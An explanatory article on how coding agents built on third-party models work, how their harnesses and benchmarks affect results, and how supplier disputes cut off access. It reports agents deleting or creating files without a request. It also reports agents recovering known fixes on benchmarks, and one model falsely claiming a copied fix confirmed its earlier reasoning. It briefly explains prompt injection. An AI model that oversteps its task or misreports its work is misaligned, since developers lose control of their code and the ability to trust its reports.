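# Coding assistants and agents built on third-party AI models: safety and reliability

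## What is a coding assistant built on another company's model?

A coding assistant is a program that uses a language model to help software developers write and change code. A language model is an AI system trained on a large amount of text, including code, to produce the text likely to follow a given piece of text. Many companies that sell coding assistants use models that other companies trained. For example, GitHub Copilot, the assistant from Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub, sends a developer's request to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another company, depending on which model the developer chose.

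The *tool maker* is the company or project that builds the programming tool and calls the model. The *model supplier* is the company that trains or hosts the model. A model is *third-party* when the tool maker did not train it and gets access to it through a contract, an interface or an open release.

Use of the more autonomous tools has grown fast. On GitHub, developers propose changes to a project as "pull requests", which its maintainers accept or refuse. AI agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*.

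### From suggestion to action

The simplest thing these tools do is *code completion*, suggesting code at the cursor that the developer can accept with a keystroke or ignore. The tool sends the model the code before and after the cursor, and the model returns a short piece to fit the gap. General chat models are surprisingly bad at this. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how they insert code at the wrong spot, repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. GitHub trained its own model for code completion.

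Speed is the other reason for a special model, because a suggestion that arrives after the developer has typed the line is useless. Copilot's completion service answered in under 200 milliseconds on average in 2024, according to Cheney's *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*. The code editor Cursor also trained a small model, Tab, which runs every time the developer types a character or moves the cursor.

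Such a model also has to learn when to show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified scoring rule. During training, the model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion the developer accepts, loses 0.25 for one the developer rejects, and gets zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model scores best by making suggestions only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's real rule was more complicated, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. However, acceptance is only a rough measure of quality, and GitHub found that optimising for it could favour lots of short, easy suggestions.

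A *next-edit suggestion* is a completion that proposes a change elsewhere in the file or project, based on recent edits. If a developer renames a variable, the tool might offer to rename it further down. GitHub tried existing models for this too, but found that the small ones performed poorly and the large ones were too slow, so it again trained its own. Copilot's next-edit suggestions at first covered only a small window around the cursor. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes extending them to the whole file.

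A *coding agent* is a model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing them and running commands until it marks the task as done. Third-party models matter most for these agents, because they need a large, capable model and few tool makers train one.

Each of these steps removes a chance for a person to stop a mistake. With completion, the developer sees a few suggested lines before accepting them into the file, and must then choose to run the code. A next-edit suggestion still needs a keystroke to accept, but the change may be far from the code the developer was thinking about. An agent can write an edit and run a command before anyone has read either.

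In logs of real sessions, agents take most of their actions without a message from the developer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 6,000 sessions in the terminal (the text window where developers type commands), in which agents took more than 355,000 actions, or about 59 per session. In the larger set of sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, the median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, contained five messages from the developer, and the median session with Cursor contained three. These counts probably exclude clicks on an approval button, so developers may have had somewhat more say than the counts indicate.

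### One bug fix, step by step

A language model produces text, and other software has to act on that text to open a file or run a test. That software, called the *harness*, builds the model's input, offers it tools, runs its commands and applies limits. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes the harness in Microsoft's code editor, and a small bug shows how it works.

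The bug comes from an example that GitHub published in November 2026 and Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026) reproduced. A shop's software looks up products in a database and keeps a copy of each in a cache, a temporary store, to reduce database queries. Each copy should last 60 seconds, but the program sets the duration to 60 and the cache measures time in milliseconds, so every copy expires after 60 milliseconds. Suppose a developer notices the symptom and types, "Product pages query the database on almost every visit. Cached products should last a minute."

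The harness first assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model gets at one step. It includes the tool maker's standing instructions, the developer's request, an outline of the project and the earlier conversation. It may also include a *rules file*, a project file of standing instructions for the agent, such as "run the tests after every change". The context also lists the available tools, with a description and request format for each. Some tools may come from an *MCP server*, a program that gives an agent extra tools or data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

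The model replies with a *tool call*, a structured request for the harness to do something, which here is to read the file that contains the product lookup. The harness checks that the request is well formed, reads the file and adds its contents to the context, completing one round. It then rebuilds the context with the file included and sends it to the model.

In the second round the model requests an edit that multiplies the 60 by 1,000, and the harness writes the change to disk. In the third it requests a test run, with a call like this:

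`{"name": "run_in_terminal", "arguments": {"command": "pytest tests/catalog"}}`

Before running a command, the harness may show a *permission prompt*, a request for the developer's approval. It may also run the command in a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and networks the agent can reach. Tools differ widely in when they use prompts and sandboxes. The harness then adds the test results to the model's context. If a test fails, the model will probably request another edit and another test run.

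If the tests pass, the model's reply in the fourth round contains no tool call, only a sentence or two reporting that cached products now last a minute. Because there is no tool call, the harness ends the loop and shows the text to the developer. It can also end the loop earlier, when the agent reaches a limit on tool calls or the developer cancels. Some projects add their own check, which can make the agent continue working. In a long session, the harness summarizes the older rounds to keep the context within the model's limit.

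This loop does not establish that the fix is right. The example contains another bug: when someone renames a product, the program updates the database but leaves the old copy in the cache. Nobody would have noticed when copies lasted 60 milliseconds, but now customers can see the old name for up to a minute. Unless a test covers renaming, the agent will report success, which will be true only of what it tested.

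File contents and test results reach the model as text, in the same context as the developer's request. An attacker who can plant text in something the agent reads may therefore get the model to treat it as an instruction. This attack is called *prompt injection*.

### Who controls what

The model supplier controls how the model is trained, what safety filters it has and when it is retired. The tool maker can pass the supplier's terms on to its customers but often cannot change them. For example, when Copilot users pick Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's outputs by default so that it can run filters that detect harmful use. GitHub leaves the model off for business customers until an administrator accepts that condition, and only certain large customers can get an exemption (GitHub, 2026). GitHub also removed a fast version of Claude Opus 4.8 from Copilot on 30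 November 2026 because Anthropic had ended access to it (Releasebot).

One company can train a model while others host it. Anthropic trains the Claude models in Copilot, and Amazon and Google host them as well as Anthropic. Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. GitHub and Microsoft run it on their own servers and send nothing to Moonshot, so Moonshot cannot shut it off. This also leaves more of the safety work to GitHub and its customers. GitHub warns that the model may be less aligned than the others in Copilot and advises customers to test it before they enable it.

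The tool maker controls the instructions, tools and default permissions, and fits them to each model. Gemini models, for instance, need reminders to make tool calls instead of describing them, according to Kasper. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz report that models at Cursor made more mistakes when given the unfamiliar format. They also describe spending weeks adapting the harness to each new model before its launch. How well an agent works depends on both the model and the tool, so a verdict on "Claude" or "Cursor" alone can mislead.

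Another company, the infrastructure provider, runs the servers and databases the software depends on. An agent reaches these with a credential, such as a password or an access token, and the provider determines which kinds exist and what each can do. A token might only allow reading data, or it might allow deleting it. It might work only in *staging*, a copy of the system for testing, or also in *production*, the live system that customers use. The provider generally cannot tell from a valid token whether a person or an agent sent the command.

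The developer chooses the task, decides which files and credentials the agent can reach, and reviews the result. In a company, an administrator may make some of these choices for everyone.

A destructive command does damage only if the model produces it, the harness runs it, and someone has left the agent access to a credential that permits it. The harm could have been prevented at any of these points, so it is hard to say afterwards whose fault it was.

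### The products in December 2026

GitHub Copilot is a clear example of a tool built on other companies' models. It added OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot*. It had added Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon about a week earlier (GitHub, 2026). The menu also includes Microsoft's own models. Since October, developers have also been able to pick Copilot Fusion, which chooses the models for them. Free Press Journal explains that it may have a cheap model draft an answer, then pass the task to a stronger one if the draft fails a quality check. A single request can therefore involve models from more than one supplier.

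The model suppliers sell agents too. Anthropic has Claude Code, OpenAI has Codex and Google has Gemini CLI. These run much the same loop as third-party tools, but the same company trains the model and builds the harness. It can therefore train the model on the exact tools it will use and change both together. Much of what researchers learn from these agents should also apply to third-party tools. For example, a model that ignores an instruction in Claude Code may well ignore it in Copilot. But studying these agents does not reveal problems between two companies, such as a harness that does not suit a new model or a supplier that ends access. The distinction matters when reading the research, because Claude Code accounts for 6,648 of the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied and Copilot for only 366, although the tool is unknown for over 9,000 more.

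Cursor was an independent tool maker until a model supplier bought it. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. It already had a separate coding tool of that name, according to Xataka's *Elon Musk pagó 60.000 millones por Cursor*. The older tool is now the terminal version of Grok Build and runs on Cursor's harness.

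The renamed product still offers third-party models from Anthropic and Google, and some open-weight ones, alongside SpaceX's own Grok models, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November but extended it temporarily. Whether a model is third-party depends on where the developer uses it. SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.5 is SpaceX's own model in Grok Build but a third-party model in GitHub Copilot.

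## How much depends on the tool rather than the model, and how is the pair tested?

A model can do much better in one coding tool than in another. But no tool works best with every model, and switching models generally changes the results more than switching tools does. The tool often has a clearer effect on cost than on success.

### How the harness changes the result

The harness controls what the model sees first. When Cursor built its agent in late 2024, models were bad at finding the code they needed, so the harness supplied the folder layout, snippets that resembled the request and shortened copies of attached files. Heule and Katz write that the harness no longer supplies most of this. It now provides a few basics, such as recently viewed files, and the model fetches the rest. This works only if the model opens the right files. In the cache example, an agent that reads only the product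 lookup could not notice that renaming a product leaves an old copy in the cache.

The choice of tools matters too. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could change one part at a time. They ran four models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. In one test they removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only a command line. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, then solved 10% of tasks instead of 25%, because it kept trying to use tools that it had learned in training but no longer had. The largest, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 69% instead of 66% and cost less than half as much to run, apparently because it could do several things with one command.

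Commands often fail, and the harness has to report the failure to the model in a useful way. Fan and colleagues' harness returns the error as text so that the model can try something else. If the model makes the same call five times in a row, the harness adds a reminder to change approach, and after eight identical failures it ends the run. The errors stay in the context, however, and Heule and Katz at Cursor found that accumulated errors make the model's later decisions worse.

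A small gap in a harness can substantially reduce how many tasks a model solves. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in three harnesses. It solved 78% and 79% of tasks in two, but only 70% in the third, the open-source tool OpenCode. The likely reason is how OpenCode handled the limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a reply cut off by the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts at the affected tasks, although a rise of that size could be chance.

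A model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so the harness also has to make room as the context fills up. Fan and colleagues compared a harness that stopped when the context was full with four that cut or summarized old material. Cutting or summarizing raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 36 percentage points when the limit was 32,000 tokens, but by less than 3 when it was 128,000. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar benefit with a limit of about 20,000 tokens. There, a harness that shortened old tool results and stepped in when the model stalled raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

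Cutting old context can remove something the model needs later. Fan and colleagues tried saving the removed text and giving the model a tool to get it back, but this did not improve success. In more than half of the set-ups with that tool, the model never used it.

### Instructions from four sources

A model's behaviour depends on the developer's request, its training, the tool maker's instructions and tool descriptions, and any rules file. Researchers call the tool maker's instructions and descriptions the *instruction stack*, which developers rarely see.

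Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (*Hidden in Plain Sight*, 2026) captured the instruction stacks of 1,886 releases of five coding agents. They ran each release in an empty folder, typed the same short test prompt and intercepted the first request to the model. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code come from model suppliers. Only the fifth agent, OpenCode, comes from a company that relies on other companies' models, and the study did not include Copilot or Cursor.

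In the latest releases, the first request sent to the model ranged from about 29,000 characters in OpenCode to 125,000 in Qwen Code. Tool definitions made up 77% of it in Claude Code, 72% in Qwen Code, 63% in OpenCode, 41% in Codex and 19% in Gemini CLI. Many of these definitions include instructions on how the model should behave. In Claude Code, the description of one tool, which coordinates several agents, is over 19,000 characters long and includes an instruction to use the tool only when the user explicitly asks. Someone who read only the agent's main instructions, the "system prompt", would miss most of what the model receives.

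A tool maker's instructions can easily conflict with a project's own. In 186 of the 493 Claude Code releases captured, the tool maker's instructions included "DO NOT ADD \*\*\*ANY\*\*\* COMMENTS unless asked". A project rules file that required a comment on every function would have contradicted this, and the model would have had to follow one or the other. More recent releases tell the model to match the amount of commenting in the surrounding code. An update like this can change the code an agent writes even if the model, the project and the request stay the same.

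Message labels do not always show who wrote an instruction. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labeled as the user's, and both sometimes insert a reply on the model's behalf thanking the user for the context. A model that gives priority to the user's messages may therefore give the same priority to text the user never wrote.

Most releases don't change the stack, but some change it drastically. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others, which cut the first request from about 78,000 characters to 20,000. The next day's release restored them. Paixão and colleagues also looked for the developers' reasons for changes to the four open-source agents. Of 496 sets of changes, 48% came with an explanation of why the instructions themselves had changed, and only 13 mentioned safety or security. That is probably an undercount,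 because some changes that developers described as fixing the model's behaviour may also have made the agent safer.

Paixão and colleagues did not test which instruction takes precedence when instructions conflict. This probably depends on the model. Heule and Katz report that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude handles imprecise ones better. A loosely worded rules file may therefore work with one model but cause problems after a switch to another.

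### One model in several harnesses

In older comparisons, the harness seemed to matter a lot. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 23.2% of SWE-bench tasks in one harness and 38.8% in another, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

More recent evidence comes from the security company Endor Labs. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Each task involves code that was once part of a security fix, but the agent is not told this. The functional score is the share of tasks in which the agent's code passes the project's ordinary tests, and the secure score is the share in which it also passes the security tests.

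*GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, April 2026) reported a gap of 26 percentage points between two harnesses running the same model. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, June 2026) reported revised scores after finding that agents had copied or memorized answers and that the security scoring contained mistakes.

| Model and harness | Functional, April | Functional, revised | Secure, April | Secure, revised |
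|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 61.5% | 62.6% | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 87.2% | 84.9% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 87.2% | 76.5% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 91.1% | 79.9% | 22.9% | 18.4% |

Endor sells security products, and its benchmark page promotes one as the "security harness" that coding agents lack. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code and that the harness matters.

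The differences for Claude Opus 4.7 are small enough to be chance. The functional gap for GPT-5.5 is too large for that, even at the revised 22 points, but its cause is unclear. Plate looked at 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex and that at least one other pair solved. An older model, GPT-5.4, had failed 16 of the same tasks in Codex, which suggests a problem with the harness or the way Endor connected it to the tests. But at least one failure looks more like the model's mistake, because GPT-5.5 called a function with an argument that the function does not accept.

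All four Claude models that Endor had previously tested in both tools scored higher in Cursor than in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower in Cursor, at 63.1% compared with 83.2% in Claude Code. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, attributes this mainly to the time limit. The model needed about 45% more steps in Cursor, where 65 of the 200 tasks hit the limit on the first attempt, compared with 20 in Claude Code. In 32 of those 65, Cursor had no edits to submit.

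GitHub compared Copilot's command-line agent with the model suppliers' own agents, using two Claude models and two GPT models on five benchmarks. It gave the agents the same context size and reasoning setting. Neither side won consistently. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Copilot did better than Claude Code with the Claude models and worse than Codex with the GPT models. GitHub calls the results level because the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs. Copilot used fewer tokens in most of the comparisons. GitHub has an interest in this result, and on the smaller benchmarks it reported the best of five runs, so its scores there are higher than a developer should expect from a single attempt.

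The best independent test is by Liu and Han, at Shandong University. They ran seven models in three tools, Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical repeat changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the tool also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

No harness was best overall. Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, and in eight of the 12 comparisons between pairs of harnesses, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. But OpenCode trailed by 8 or 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, as described above, and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. That lead shrank to less than 2 points on the easier tasks.

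Endor's result for GPT-5.5 probably reflects the combination of that harness, those models and Endor's set-up rather than a general weakness in Codex. GitHub found Codex about level with Copilot when both used the same model. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that by September, Codex with the newer GPT-6 Astra was passing 82.1% of Endor's functional tests. Set-up alone can also change scores greatly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

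Harnesses can differ much more in cost than in success rate. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and Liu and Han detected no gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, however, the cost per attempt differed by only 8% between the cheapest and most expensive harness. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task across three harnesses and two models, while success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses. A team choosing a harness should therefore measure the cost with its own model as well as looking up success rates.

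### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can complete a task and still do things it should not along the way. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 7,400 tasks to measure this. The tasks fall into three groups: writing code, managing files, and running or testing code.

The benchmark tracks 11 kinds of failure. Four concern code: breaking a file's syntax, altering surrounding code, changing how other code must call a function, and rewriting text inside a function that should have stayed the same. Four concern files: creating, updating or deleting them without a request, and reading the wrong ones. The other three are unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up, wasted computing resources and failure to do the task.

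Do and colleagues tested four harnesses on a sample of about 1,000 tasks each. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in three open-source harnesses, smolagents, OpenHands and Agno. The fourth, Claude Code, was run only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the effect of that harness cannot be separated from the effect of the model. All four models date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. The comparison between harnesses is still useful because the same model behaved very differently in different harnesses.

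| What GPT-5 did | smolagents | OpenHands | Agno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke syntax when writing code | 6.67% | 0.17% | 31.83% |
| Changed a function's description when writing code | 50.50% | 59.33% | 31.00% |
| Deleted the wrong file when managing files | 24.00% | 16.50% | 12.00% |
| Created an unrequested file when running or testing code | 41.00% | 21.00% | 2.50% |

These failures vary a lot in seriousness. A changed description does not affect how the program runs, while a deleted file might break it. The study's highest failure rate was 98.5%, for reading the wrong files, but an agent failed if it missed a necessary file or opened even one unnecessary file. Low rates can also mislead, as when Agno created few unrequested files while running or testing code but failed 98% of those tasks.

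The harness plausibly causes some of the differences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenHands made unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up, such as installing packages, in 53% of the running and testing tasks, compared with 11% for smolagents and 5% for Agno using the same model. Do and colleagues trace OpenHands' problems partly to a file tool that combines reading with writing, so the model can edit files even when it only needs to read them.

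The study has weaknesses. Do and colleagues had to write their own file tools for smolagents, so the results for smolagents partly reflect their work. They also used an AI judge for four of the 11 measures. Its ratings matched people's at least 92% of the time on three of these, but only 72% of the time on the fourth, whether the agent had done the task.

Code-Kit is meant to reduce failures by giving the agent narrower tools, such as one that can edit only the body of a single function. Before the task starts, a separate model reads the request and selects the relevant tools and written rules. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Code-Kit reduced the average failure rate from 12.8% to 6.1% in smolagents (a 52% relative reduction) and from 18.2% to 12.3% in OpenHands (32%). With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the relative reductions were 12% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands.

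Written rules alone hardly changed the average, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Providing all the new tools at once reduced the average, but in smolagents it also raised the agent's task failure rate from 32% to 53%, perhaps partly because the model sometimes picked the wrong tool.

However, the average gives the same weight to a changed description as to a deleted file. Code-Kit almost eliminated changes to function text in smolagents, but unrequested deletions fell only from 3.3% to 2.5%. In OpenHands, the model could still bypass the narrower tools by using the ordinary editor and command line.

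### What benchmarks measure and miss

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a project with something to fix or build, then run tests on the result. SWE-bench Verified was long the main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of its tasks in a harness called SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4 later solved 73.2% in the same harness, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. In Liu and Han's 2026 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 422 of 447 tasks, and 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest. Scores this high leave too little room to separate the best models.

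The answers are also public, because the tasks come from open-source projects that have since fixed the bugs. Kasper explains that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could sometimes reproduce the official fixes from memory. Agents can also look up the answers. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked web access.

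Endor told agents not to recover existing fixes, but Compagna still confirmed 182 cases across Endor's leaderboard in which they did. In 137 of these, the model had apparently memorized the fix. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 found a corrected copy of the code among the project's installed packages and copied it character for character. It then wrote that the copy confirmed its reasoning, although the log contains no earlier attempt at a solution. After the re-evaluation, Claude Opus 4.8's functional score in Cursor fell from 84.9% to 75.4%. Remembering a known fix is fine in everyday work, but it reveals little about how an agent will handle a company's private code.

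Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder or closer to real work. SWE-bench Pro has tasks that need broader changes, and Terminal-Bench tests work on the command line. Haynes reports that the best result on Endor's benchmark in September came from Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, which scored 87.2% for functionality and 37.4% for security.

Tool makers have also built their own tests. Microsoft's VSC-Bench covers conversations with several requests, use of MCP tools and work in a browser. Kasper says the team benchmarks harness changes that might affect the agent's behaviour before adopting them. CursorBench takes its tasks from real Cursor sessions and covers planning and code review as well as editing, according to the research group Epoch AI. These tests should predict the experience in each product better than public tests do, but each company chooses the tasks used to judge its own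 product.

Even a realistic benchmark can leave out much of what matters to a developer. In GitHub's comparison, for example, each agent got a single request and could use all its tools without asking permission. The test therefore could not show whether an agent asks good questions or respects a developer's refusal.

Tool makers can learn more from live use. Cursor gives different versions of its harness to different users and compares the results. One measure, the "Keep Rate", is the share of an agent's code that is still in the project after a set time. Another uses a language model to read the developer's next message. A new request suggests the work was good, while a pasted error message suggests it was not. Reasonable ideas can fail these tests. Heule and Katz, for example, tried a more expensive model for summarizing old context and found almost no benefit.

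Live measures also miss some problems. Developers may keep bad code because they have not read it, or move on to the next feature and discover the bug a week later. Customers cannot run these measures for the whole product, so they depend on what the tool maker chooses to publish.

### How many tasks does a fair test need?

Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has made its coding agent worse. The agent used to succeed on 80% of tasks and now succeeds on 75%. The company accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If it tests each version on a separate random set of tasks, the number it needs per version is roughly:

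*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. The middle part measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the drop the company wants to detect. With only 200 tasks per version, the company would detect that drop less than a quarter of the time.

The company can do better by giving both versions the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set by luck. The number of tasks it needs then depends on how many change outcome. Suppose 9% go from success to failure and 4% go the other way. That is 13% in total, the same share as in Liu and Han's repeats on the hardest tasks, and the company would need only about 400 tasks. Liu and Han calculate, with a somewhat different test, that 445 tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

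Few teams have 400 suitable tasks from their own projects, but a smaller set can still catch a serious failure. By the first formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 36 tasks per version.

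## What happens when the model supplier changes or withdraws the model?

A coding tool can lose access to a model because two companies have a dispute, and its users have no say. More often, the supplier retires the model on a published date or starts answering requests for it with a newer one. Occasionally a model gets worse for weeks before anyone works out why. Developers can't prevent most of this, but testing an alternative in advance can make it far less disruptive.

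### The OpenAI and Cursor dispute

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) to end access on 12 November, giving Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep using existing models until then but would not get new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

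OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, citing the conduct of two companies that are now part of SpaceX. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). A popular coding tool like Cursor handles many model outputs, so OpenAI had a plausible reason to worry about who owned it. OpenAI also said that Astra's capabilities made OpenAI more accountable for how customers used the model.

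Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, as The Indian Express reported in *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). That small share made the loss bearable for Cursor, which also had Grok 4.5, but was less reassuring for a developer who used an OpenAI model all day.

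OpenAI may have had a commercial motive too. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex by removing a leading alternative harness for OpenAI's models. Anthropic also competes with SpaceX's models, but its co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported that Anthropic was renting SpaceX's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX.

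On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without giving an end date. On 2 December, two days after Cursor became Grok Build, the companies announced a new agreement. It brought the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, to the tool and added stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, Constantin reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI also credited technical progress by the two teams. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

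OpenAI has not explained the new protections in detail, so outsiders can't judge whether they solve the problem it raised in August. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have hoped to sign OpenAI as a data centre customer.

Cursor's users kept access to the older OpenAI models, but for three months they didn't know whether they would. They also had little legal protection. European Union rules give cloud customers a right to switch providers on two months' notice, but The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that these rules don't protect customers whose provider leaves. It is also unsettled whether the rules cover access to a model.

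### What a developer's own key would have kept

An API key is a credential that lets software use a supplier's models and charges the use to an account. Normally the tool maker uses its own key and pays the supplier. Many tools also accept the developer's key, so the developer pays the supplier directly and does not depend on the tool maker's contract.

OpenAI told Cursor users that they would be able to keep using its models in the desktop app's chat and agent features with their own API key, at OpenAI's ordinary prices. A ChatGPT subscription would not cover the cost. The key would not work for cloud agents, automations, the command-line tool, the Auto setting that chooses a model, or Tab completions. The cutoff would not have stopped Tab, which runs on Cursor's own model. A team that relied on cloud agents would have lost OpenAI's models there, even with its own key.

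Developers who use their own API key still depend on the tool maker. In *Cursor not using my OpenAI API key*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, user1131 asked why requests were still going to Cursor's servers. The reply was that all AI requests go there. Using your own key changes who pays and whose contract applies, but Cursor could still have blocked the requests.

Developers could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor. The extension has its own agent and works even if Cursor doesn't offer OpenAI's models. But switching to it means changing the harness, and the same model can perform quite differently in a different harness.

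### Windsurf in 2025

Anthropic gave another tool maker, Windsurf, much less time. In early June 2025, Windsurf, which makes a code editor with an AI agent, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of its direct supply of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with less than a week's notice (*Statement on Anthropic Model Availability*, 2025, now on the site of Cognition, Windsurf's later owner). Windsurf found some capacity with other companies that host Claude, but not enough for everyone. It removed direct access for free and trial users, told them to use their own API keys, and discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

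Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude days after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the planned purchase was the main reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

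OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and top researchers, and Cognition bought the rest of the company, according to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reported that Windsurf and Anthropic were "friends again". By 16 July, paying users had regained direct access to a Claude model, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

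Windsurf's users lost models for about six weeks because of a purchase that was never completed, while Cursor's users kept theirs when Cursor was bought. Developers also can't use Kaplan's reasoning to predict what a supplier will do next. A year later, Anthropic was willing to sell Claude through a tool owned by SpaceX, which trains a direct competitor. Developers have good reason to prepare for a cutoff when a tool changes ownership, but they can't tell from the change which supplier will leave or how soon.

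### Retirement and rerouting

A model's withdrawal is more predictable than a change to it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized ones, including its Codex coding models. Preview models may get only two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December.

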